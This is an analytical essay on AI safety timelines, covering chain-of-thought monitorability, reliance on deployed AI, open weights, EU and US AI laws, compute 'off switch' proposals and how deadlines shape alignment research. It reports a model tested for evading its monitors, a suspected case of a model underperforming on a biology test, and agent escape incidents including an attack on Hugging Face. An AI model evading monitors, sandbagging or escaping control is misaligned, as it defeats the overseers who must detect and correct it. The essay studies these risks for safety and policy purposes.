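Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In the company's other tests, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol did. OpenAI's results therefore describe a model that behaved better but would be harder to catch if it misbehaved. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how much the behaviour tests can be trusted. Mowshowitz suspects that a later version of Astra recognised a biology test and underperformed, which is a reason for some caution.

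Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored the 2025 paper, so the company almost certainly knew about the risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once. Several safety experts worried less about the design's effect on Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

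Researchers can roughly measure such a decline. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that a second AI model grade the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). But Korbak and colleagues leave open what level of monitorability is enough for safety. If a monitor catches 90% of serious misbehaviour, it has a 41% chance of missing at least one of five independent incidents. If it catches only 70%, that chance rises to 83%. The weaker monitor is much worse but still worth having, and there is no obvious score at which a monitor becomes useless.

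A developer can reverse the loss of readable reasoning in its own models. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier version if readability drops during training, and weighing the loss before adopting a new design. They also warn against protecting readability unconditionally, since training that directly shapes a model's reasoning might make the model safer. Going back gets harder if the less readable design is also cheaper and every competitor already uses it. The field would probably lose readable reasoning over several years, though an individual company might be able to name the model where this happened.

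### Reliance on deployed systems

A monitor that catches a dangerous model is of limited use if switching the model off would be too disruptive. In the first month of letting AI schedule its operations, a hospital could go back to its human schedulers the same day. Five years later, those schedulers may have left, and the hospital may have planned its staffing around the extra operations the AI lets it fit in. Withdrawing the system would then mean months of cancelled surgery, so managers would reasonably demand much stronger evidence of danger before agreeing.

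As a technology spreads, its suppliers and customers also gain an interest in defending it, the part of Collingridge's argument that *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasises. Kulveit and colleagues add, in their account of gradual disempowerment, that anyone who goes back to earlier methods may lose out to competitors.

AI companies depend on their own products too. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code. If it withdrew its coding agents for two weeks and that rise disappeared, it would lose as much code as it used to merge in fourteen weeks. Code volume is a crude measure of progress, so the real loss might be smaller. Still, the engineers best placed to notice that a model is dangerous would be among those with the most to lose from withdrawing it.

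The time an organisation would need to restore its service without AI would measure this reliance more directly than the number of firms using AI, because a firm can use a tool every day and still be able to drop it. An organisation could find this out by switching the system off for a day, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

The suspension of two Anthropic models under US export controls showed that governments could still force the withdrawal of a leading model in 2026. Customers could presumably switch to another model, so this is better evidence that people can manage without one product than that they can manage without AI. Reliance on AI can also fall again if organisations retrain people and keep alternatives ready. The opportunity to withdraw AI has no single end date, since a bank might become dependent on it years before a school does.

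### Released weights

Control is much harder to recover after a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. People normally use a closed model through computers that the developer or its partners run, so the developer can repair, restrict or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't change or delete the copies on other people's machines.

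The window therefore closes permanently on a definite date for an individual open-weight model. For an ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers, it closes when the first open model acquires it. How much warning people get depends on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI's index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so an open model 7 points behind would trail by about six months. During those months, people could observe the ability in models that somebody can still switch off, and fix some of the weaknesses it exploits. The lag could grow if companies stopped publishing their best models, or shrink if open developers caught up.

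In its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's technical governance team expects companies to release highly capable models openly unless governments intervene. As capable models spread, more groups can do advanced AI research, and a pause becomes harder to coordinate. The team is pessimistic about relying on better defences instead, because some weapons, including biological ones, appear much easier to make than to defend against.

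This argument is weaker for computer security. A model that can exploit this year's browser flaws becomes less dangerous once people install the patches, even though copies of it remain. Open release also helps oversight by letting outside researchers study the model without the restrictions that OpenAI placed on METR's investigators. But the developer still can't withdraw the model if the defences turn out to be inadequate.

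### Legal dates that move

Laws also create sharp dates. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

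A regulator may need much longer to learn how to use such powers. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

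In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the agent incidents. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies had filed reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing.

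In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies within weeks. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information. The Act exempts some research activities, so whether it applies to incidents during internal tests may be disputed. Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might instead have failed to assess the risks of that research.

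Other parts of the Act will now take effect later. Duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities.

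The Commission originally proposed to link the start of these duties to readiness, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman (2026). Waiting for readiness spares companies from following unfinished rules, but the duties may never start if the standards keep being delayed. A fixed date puts more pressure on everyone but can still come too early. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to add safeguards by a set date or when a model reaches a certain ability.

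The postponement also adds to the problem of reliance. Under the Act, high-risk systems in use before the new dates are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. A company that sells a recruitment system in November 2027 could therefore face fewer obligations than one that first sells a similar system a month later, which gives firms some reason to deploy early.

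The amendment delayed the rules for one set of harms but tightened them for another. It added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), these large developers must publish a plan for managing serious risks, including how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Developers could not recall stolen weights, just as they cannot recall weights they have deliberately released.

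New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days. New York's 72 hours start when a company establishes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. In July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack two days after its monitoring exposed the agents. New York's rule would probably have made little difference unless the signs in May and June had already given OpenAI reasonable grounds to believe an incident had happened.

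Large developers must also give the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This duty might have helped more, since the attack began in an internal test.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of whether companies follow the safety rules, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Audits can help find incidents that a company hasn't noticed and so can't report by any deadline. Their value will depend on what auditors can see and whether they understand it.

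New York has been preparing to enforce its law. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Public embarrassment may be a stronger incentive to comply than the fine.

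### A political opening that widened

Opportunities to pass AI laws also depend on politics, so they can grow again after shrinking. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

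The opportunity for states then seemed to narrow. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a proposed law on frontier AI was "unfixable", and the bill died after passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

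The November midterm elections changed the outlook. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. By then, Republican Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the failed Utah bill, had defeated a sitting senator in his party's primary. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

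The July version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep stronger state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that the outline would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. The bill's Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes.

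None of this guarantees a federal law. The new Democratic majorities have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 if every member votes. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special AI panel that might reduce their influence.

When an opportunity reopens may matter more than whether it does. If an AI safety law had an independent 20% chance of passing in each two-year Congress, it would have a 49% chance of passing within six years. That is fairly encouraging if the danger accumulates slowly, but not if a system able to take over arrives in the second year. Fiefia made a similar point, that "three years is a lifetime in AI", when he criticised a federal proposal to freeze state AI laws for three years (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

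### Building the ability to stop

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes between a Halt and an Off Switch, which could make the timing easier. A Halt is an international moratorium on advanced AI development. An Off Switch is the technology, law and institutions that would let countries impose a Halt if they chose to. The agenda argues that everyone should want the ability to halt development, even if they disagree about whether to use it.

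To restrict AI training, governments would need to know who has the specialised chips used for advanced AI, and to monitor those chips well enough to detect forbidden training. They would also need an agreement on what to restrict, a way to enforce it and a plan for emergencies. They probably couldn't set all this up in the weeks after an alarming discovery.

Such a scheme is easier to imagine while the most advanced models require many thousands of chips, but the agenda warns that this could change. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train, inspectors can find any group of more than 1,000, and better methods halve the number required each year. Training would fall below the inspectors' limit in about 6.6 years. If countries needed four years to negotiate and build the system, they would have to start within about 2.6 years, even if they never expected to use it. If inspectors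 learned to find groups of 500, countries would gain another year.

In this example, a smooth trend ends in a fairly sharp deadline, though nobody could calculate its date without knowing all the numbers. The deadline moves when detection improves. But once dangerous training needs only hardware that is common and untracked, regaining the ability to stop it would be very difficult.

Some of the necessary work has begun for other reasons. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department acted to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power from restricted chips through overseas data centres. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were. Lau and colleagues describe these steps as part of a dispute over exports to China. The steps could help governments keep track of chips, but because they target China,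 they may also make it less willing to join an international agreement.

Existing legal powers are narrower than an Off Switch. The EU can keep a model off its market, but this wouldn't necessarily stop a company from training it elsewhere or using it internally. The Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but that wouldn't necessarily prevent training or internal use either. Amodei's proposal would let regulators block training as well as deployment, but only within one country.

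The MIRI agenda says its own plan would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and wouldn't be a complete strategy. It rates the risk of lasting, harmful political control as medium under this plan and high under the alternative of a US national project. That risk is a serious concern with any institution that has the power to stop a technology worldwide. The case for an Off Switch is strongest if countries can build it in stages, limit who may use it and avoid concentrating a great deal of power in the first stage.

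### Is a closing window just a softer deadline?

People can use the phrase "closing window" as loosely as "deadline". A campaigner can say a window is closing without naming a date, so no particular day can prove the claim wrong. The phrase still creates urgency, which helps anyone seeking money or votes. Collingridge's dilemma isn't enough to support the claim that a window is closing, because people can apply it to any new technology, including those that regulators later brought under control.

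Anyone who claims that an opportunity is narrowing should be able to say what is shrinking and why it won't easily grow back. By this standard, the warning about readable reasoning is fairly well supported. Korbak and colleagues said in advance what developers might lose, and OpenAI later reported a loss. But the evidence compares only two models from one company, and developers may still be able to reverse the loss. No one seriously disputes that releasing model weights is irreversible, but we don't know how dangerous the next open model will be.

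American politics in 2026 doesn't fit well with the idea that opportunities to pass AI laws are steadily narrowing. Events in Utah in February and Colorado in May suggested such a trend, but events by November didn't follow it. Growing industry influence could still narrow the opportunities later.

The case for building an Off Switch soon depends on how quickly the computing power needed for dangerous AI is falling. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists this trend as an open research question. Its argument for preparing early is sensible even without the figure, since the work would take years, but nobody can use that argument to work out how many years remain.

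False urgency also has drawbacks. Lawmakers who act before they understand a technology may write rules they later have to abandon. The EU set a date for its duties for high-risk AI systems before the necessary standards existed, then postponed that date six days before it arrived. Colorado weakened its law before learning much from enforcing it. These episodes don't prove that waiting would have been better, since an early law can also give people something to improve.

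This objection applies less to incident reporting, tests of how well an organisation manages without AI, and registers of advanced chips. These measures add knowledge or keep options open, and would be useful whether a window closed in 2028 or stayed open for decades. The value of a detailed technical standard or a permanent ban depends much more on lawmakers judging the timing correctly.

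## Whether deadline talk distorts research priorities

A register of advanced chips is useful no matter when the deadline falls, but most alignment researchers have to choose between projects that produce results at different times. A graduate student can spend the next year testing today's models for deception, or the next five years developing a theory of how AI systems come to have goals. If she expects AI to be able to take over within two years, she will probably choose the tests. If most of her colleagues do the same and the forecast is wrong, perhaps nobody will develop the theory.

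### What a date is good for

A research group without a date can always say that its work will be useful eventually. With one, it has to ask which projects it could finish, and get developers to use, in time. An early date favours some subjects over others: safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant if powerful AI comes soon, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

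Another reason to plan for an early date is Cotton-Barratt's point that few other people will have prepared for one. Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill examine this argument in their rough note for Forethought that compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates for the full automation of AI research. They define "leverage" as the impact a strategy would have if AI arrived at a given time, however likely that time is.

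Experienced people who can start work at once plausibly have the most leverage for preventing an AI takeover in scenarios where powerful AI arrives in 2027. Funders should focus on scenarios where it arrives closer to 2035, because new organisations need time to hire and train people, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing a small group from seizing power with AI's help, should tentatively plan for even later arrival.

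Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future afterwards goes well, and Taylor and MacAskill estimate that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes automated in 2035 instead of 2027. This weakens the case for focusing on 2027, even for experienced researchers. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would need to cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do more good there.

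Those figures are uncertain. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, Taylor gives the 2035 world 0.27 and MacAskill gives it 0.068, a fourfold difference. They say that on another day they could easily have ranked the 2027 world highest.

Plans for an early date are also fairly easy to change. If 2029 arrives without a dramatic event, a team that has been building monitoring tools can begin slower work, whereas a team that spent those years on theory can't go back and build the tools. But postponing slow work has a drawback too, since a training programme that starts in 2029 won't produce experienced researchers until well into the 2030s.

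### What people may neglect

Ord's essay for Forethought on broad timelines gives examples of work that would have looked poor after three years. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

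Ord chose successful examples, and plenty of new organisations never grow. Still, growth matters a great deal if there is time for it. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035, and it would give up that growth if it spent everything on the early date.

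*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disputes the idea that short timelines count against slow theoretical work. It argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could guide the AI systems that later take over alignment research. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This seems right about theory, as long as the AI does the work honestly, but it applies less to institutions, because an AI system could continue a partial proof more easily than it could finish setting up an inspection agency.

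Predictions that AGI will arrive soon can also encourage governments to race. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in a book-length essay that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that the survival of the free world was at stake. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) replied that leaders who believe this could justify almost any measure to win, such as nationalising laboratories, restricting foreign researchers or banning certain large models. He compares the danger to the red scares of the Cold War. In his view, if AGI arrived even a decade later, different policies would make sense, because countries could use the time for alignment research and building mutual trust.

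Kannegieter's technical reasons for doubting the 2027 date now look weak. He wrote that language models can't reason, and cited a best score of 43% on a set of abstract puzzles. His point about policy doesn't depend on them, but by the same logic, if AGI is three years away, some of the measures he calls desperate may be sensible.

An early deadline doesn't have to favour racing, either. A government that fears its rival will try to build the AI first, while one that fears the AI more may try to stop everyone from building it. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most new forecasts don't matter to anyone with a strong intervention. On this view, a plan that depends on every small change in the forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. That argument is more plausible for a campaign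 than for a five-year research project, which the researcher may not have time to finish.

Naming a year damages credibility when that year passes and nothing happens. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets treated *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, as a sharp prediction. Kokotajlo meant it as an illustration, and by the time he was writing it, 2027 was no longer his median estimate for when AI would arrive. Ord says forecasters may mean a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He worries that the public will then dismiss everyone who warned about AI, including those who never named a year.

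Some people who take AI risk seriously have discussed when they should reconsider. In the debate about *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one participant thought 2032 or 2034 more reasonable than 2028, since growth in computing power would probably slow around 2030. But the participant saw little value in agreeing on a year, because people should expect to change their minds a lot before then.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

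In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and expected existing alignment methods to fail because people couldn't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

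The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and use vast amounts of computing power to put it to work on superintelligence. To align that first system, it would:

- use AI to help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone;
- search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model;
- deliberately train misaligned models and check that its tests caught them.

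OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and didn't promise success. It also set a fairly demanding test, requiring any solution to come with evidence that would convince other machine-learning and safety researchers.

Along with the deadline, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over the four years. But *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to this. Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

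In May 2024, ten months into the four years, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people and moved its remaining members to other jobs. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The pledge had been vaguer than it sounded. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the last year. Because the pledge was based on OpenAI's computing power in July 2023, the promised amount would also become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had provided a quarter of that amount each year while its total computing power doubled annually, the team's share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

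After the team broke up, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for future ones. Deadline thinking does not seem to explain this emphasis, since OpenAI had promised resources for long-range research because of its four-year goal. According to Leike, the competing pressure came from products. A company loses customers immediately when a product is late, but nobody had set a penalty for neglecting a research goal for 2027.

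The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI scientist Jakub Pachocki's September 2026 warning suggests that the problem is still unsolved. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company still funds alignment research and has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent researchers.

Researchers still disagree about the plan to automate alignment research. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which also summarises memos written for a 2026 summit on existential risk, reports that some attendees considered the plan viable. Others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

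### Anthropic's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set Anthropic a narrower goal of reaching the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems." He wanted something like a brain scan that could find a tendency to lie or seek power, even in a model that behaved well in tests.

Researchers had recently made real progress. Individual neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated ideas, but Anthropic and others had found a way to pick out combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts. Anthropic identified more than 30 million of these in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It had also begun to trace how such concepts work together. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept of Dallas activates Texas, which helps activate Austin.

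Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be 3% at best. But interpretability tools had shown some practical use. In one experiment, a team hid a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability.

Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability, on its current course, will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's 2027 target for interpretability is closer to his date for powerful AI than to his forecast for the research. The target was somewhat more modest than a full diagnosis, so it doesn't contradict the forecast, but 2027 looks more like the date when people would need the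 tools than the date when they could expect them.

Amodei cited the short time available to argue for more investment by Anthropic and its competitors, and for export controls on chips to China. If democracies were one or two years ahead, he argued, they could use some of that lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. This makes racing part of the safety plan, which works only if the leader later agrees to slow down. A company or government may be reluctant to do that.

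Dario Amodei didn't treat his 2027 target for interpretability as a sharp deadline. He called the race between interpretability and AI progress "not an all-or-nothing matter", since every advance in interpretability helps people find some problems. A tool that arrives in 2029 would miss the target but could still make later models safer.

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a response to Amodei's essay, doubts that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Its author once believed it was. If this criticism is right, a deadline could make a poor choice of method more harmful, because a field that has put most of its people on one approach would have little time left to try another.

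Anthropic's progress toward the goal is hard to judge because Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most". A scan that found 80% of a model's flaws might meet the target but still miss every sign of deception. His calls for a slower pace in 2026 suggest he wants more time for safety work in general.

### What funders and researchers report

No study seems to have measured whether deadline talk distorts alignment research. Measuring this would be difficult because it requires knowing the right balance of research priorities. The closest evidence comes from what funders and researchers say about their own choices.

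Coefficient Giving is probably the most important case because of its size. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, it gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, another large funder. In May 2026, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that shorter timelines had changed how the team worked. It now put more effort into identifying a gap, finding someone to fill it and helping that person start an organisation, instead of waiting for applications. This takes much more staff time per dollar granted, so the team closed one of its open calls for proposals.

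A shorter timeline led the grantmaker Coefficient Giving to build institutions faster, which is not what critics of deadlines would predict. The projects it wanted included more outside auditors and technology for checking that countries keep their agreements. But applicants with ideas that Coefficient Giving hadn't thought of lost one way to get money. It would have preferred to keep that option open while pursuing its own projects, and blamed a shortage of staff, so the shorter timeline was only part of the reason.

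The 59 respondents to the survey of summit attendees rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, or slightly fewer. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

These answers show that when people expected AGI was correlated with what they prioritized, but not that their timelines caused their priorities. People who expected AGI sooner also tended, weakly, to think the overall risk was higher. Commenters pointed out that most attendees came from one part of the AI safety world, and that some had read memos promoting particular priorities before answering. The question was also unclear about whether more money for one problem had to mean less for another.

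Respondents could also choose up to three fields that most needed extra resources. They chose advocacy and policy most often, while only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Short timelines may have turned people away from research, but respondents may instead have thought that research already had more support.

*Expert Survey* asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical research by importance and tractability. Early warning and monitoring received particularly high ratings. These could be sensible priorities under almost any forecast, so the ratings don't show whether a deadline influenced them. A better test would be to tell half the experts to assume AGI in 2030 and half to assume 2045, then compare their rankings. This would show how much the date mattered, though not which ranking was right.

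### Evidence from outside AI

*The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018), by Zhu, Yang and Hsee, reports five experiments in which people chose between tasks with different payoffs. People were more likely to choose the worse-paid task when it appeared to expire soon, even though they had enough time to do the better-paid one. The effect weakened when the experimenters drew attention to the payoffs.

A funder might make the same mistake by choosing a small project because it fits the next twelve months, without comparing it with a larger one. But the experiments involved small rewards, and people could see which task paid more. In alignment research, nobody knows how much each project would achieve, and the time limit may be real. If powerful AI arrives in two years, someone who chooses a two-year project over a ten-year one is responding to a real deadline.

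Climate policy is a closer comparison, because its researchers and campaigners have argued about the effects of naming a date. In 2018, the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners turned this into a warning that the world had twelve years left. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues objected and urged the IPCC to challenge the idea of a deadline openly. They worried that a fixed date could lead to cynicism or despair once it passed, and could help to justify drastic emergency measures.

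Supporters of the 2030 date can reply that governments easily put off distant goals, and that the date came from a calculation about emissions. A target for a particular year also lets voters see whether a government is falling behind. The critics are still right that climate damage doesn't suddenly jump in 2030. Any warming avoided reduces the harm, so cutting emissions in 2031 would still be worthwhile.

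The comparison between climate change and AI is limited. Scientists can measure emissions and calculate roughly how much warming they cause, but nobody can do the same for the danger from AI. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, alignment work that arrives late could be useless, while late emissions cuts would still help. The worry about credibility applies more readily to AI, since a failed prediction can embarrass the people who made it whatever the risk.

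### Planning for several dates

Ord proposes a portfolio, in which people spread their work across several possible dates instead of choosing one. To show why, he uses Kokotajlo's forecast, which gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

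An example with invented numbers shows how a funder might use this. Suppose AI able to take over has a 25% chance of arriving in 2028, a 40% chance in 2034 and a 35% chance in 2044. The table shows how many percentage points each project would take off the risk.

| Project | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2034 | AI arrives in 2044 | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
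| Training programme | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.81 |

The funder can support two projects, and a second project of the same kind is half as useful as the first. A funder who plans only for 2028 will choose two sets of monitoring tools, with an expected reduction of 0.75 points. Two training programmes would give about 1.22 points, but would achieve nothing if AI came in 2028. One project of each kind gives the largest expected reduction, 1.31 points.

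The advantage of a mixture depends on how quickly returns diminish. If a second training programme were three-quarters as useful as the first, two of them would give about 1.42 points, more than the mixture. A funder might still prefer the mixture as insurance against an early date, but its expected benefit would be lower.

In his interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord wanted governments to prepare for AI to arrive early while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. He thinks most of the world does too little to prepare for early arrival. People who already work on AI risk may focus on it too much, because they hear many more appeals for quick projects than for slow ones, but he isn't sure because nobody has a full list of their projects.

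A portfolio also has drawbacks. Many projects need a minimum size to work, so a funder with a small budget may achieve more by choosing one. Staff time is limited too, which led Coefficient Giving to close its open call. Some strategies conflict. For example, a government that restricts foreign researchers to prepare for a race in 2028 will find it harder to build the trust it needs for a treaty in 2035.

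A whole field can prepare for several possible deadlines more easily than one researcher can. A researcher can't spend the same four years both on a doctorate and at a company testing its next model. She can choose what suits her and leave the other dates to other people, but then somebody has to check that those dates are covered. Otherwise, thousands of reasonable decisions could leave the field with too many people preparing for the same year.

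Ord also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't carry on as if it won't. A portfolio can become such an excuse if it lets everyone continue the work they already preferred. A funder could guard against that by stating in advance which dates each project is meant for and what would make the funder move money between dates.

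## Judging whether alignment is on track

A funder who spreads money across several dates still has to decide whether the whole effort is going fast enough. People who say that alignment is on track mean that the research will be good enough by the time it is needed. To support that claim, they need a milestone that marks when the work is needed, a date for that milestone, and a measure of how much work is left.

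Suppose, hypothetically, that alignment research will be ready in 2036. It would be about eight years late by Kokotajlo's April 2026 median forecast of mid-2028 for an "automated coder". The same research would be fourteen years early by the median forecast of 2050 for AGI that a panel of experts gave that spring.

### What the forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Over the previous three months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had estimated before. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of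 the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came out in August and moved the forecasts slightly earlier. It was still the newest on the AI Futures Project's website in late November. Its forecasts rely mostly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that these engineers were already twice as fast with AI, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

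The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date is around May 2028. If the true uplift in August was only 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029. The project's full model tends to give earlier dates because the doubling time shrinks as AI does more of the work. According to a reader's comment quoting the model's output under the AI Futures Project's post, this method gave Kokotajlo a median of October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031.

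Another reader objected that a large speed-up for programmers doesn't show that AI can manage without them, since AI that makes programmers twenty times faster might still produce nothing on its own. Someone replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a reasonable sign of how much is left to automate. This is plausible, but a company could find its engineers far more productive with AI and still be unwilling to lose the last few.

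The August update also clarified that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Anyone who measures alignment against those dates is therefore asking whether it would be ready under those conditions.

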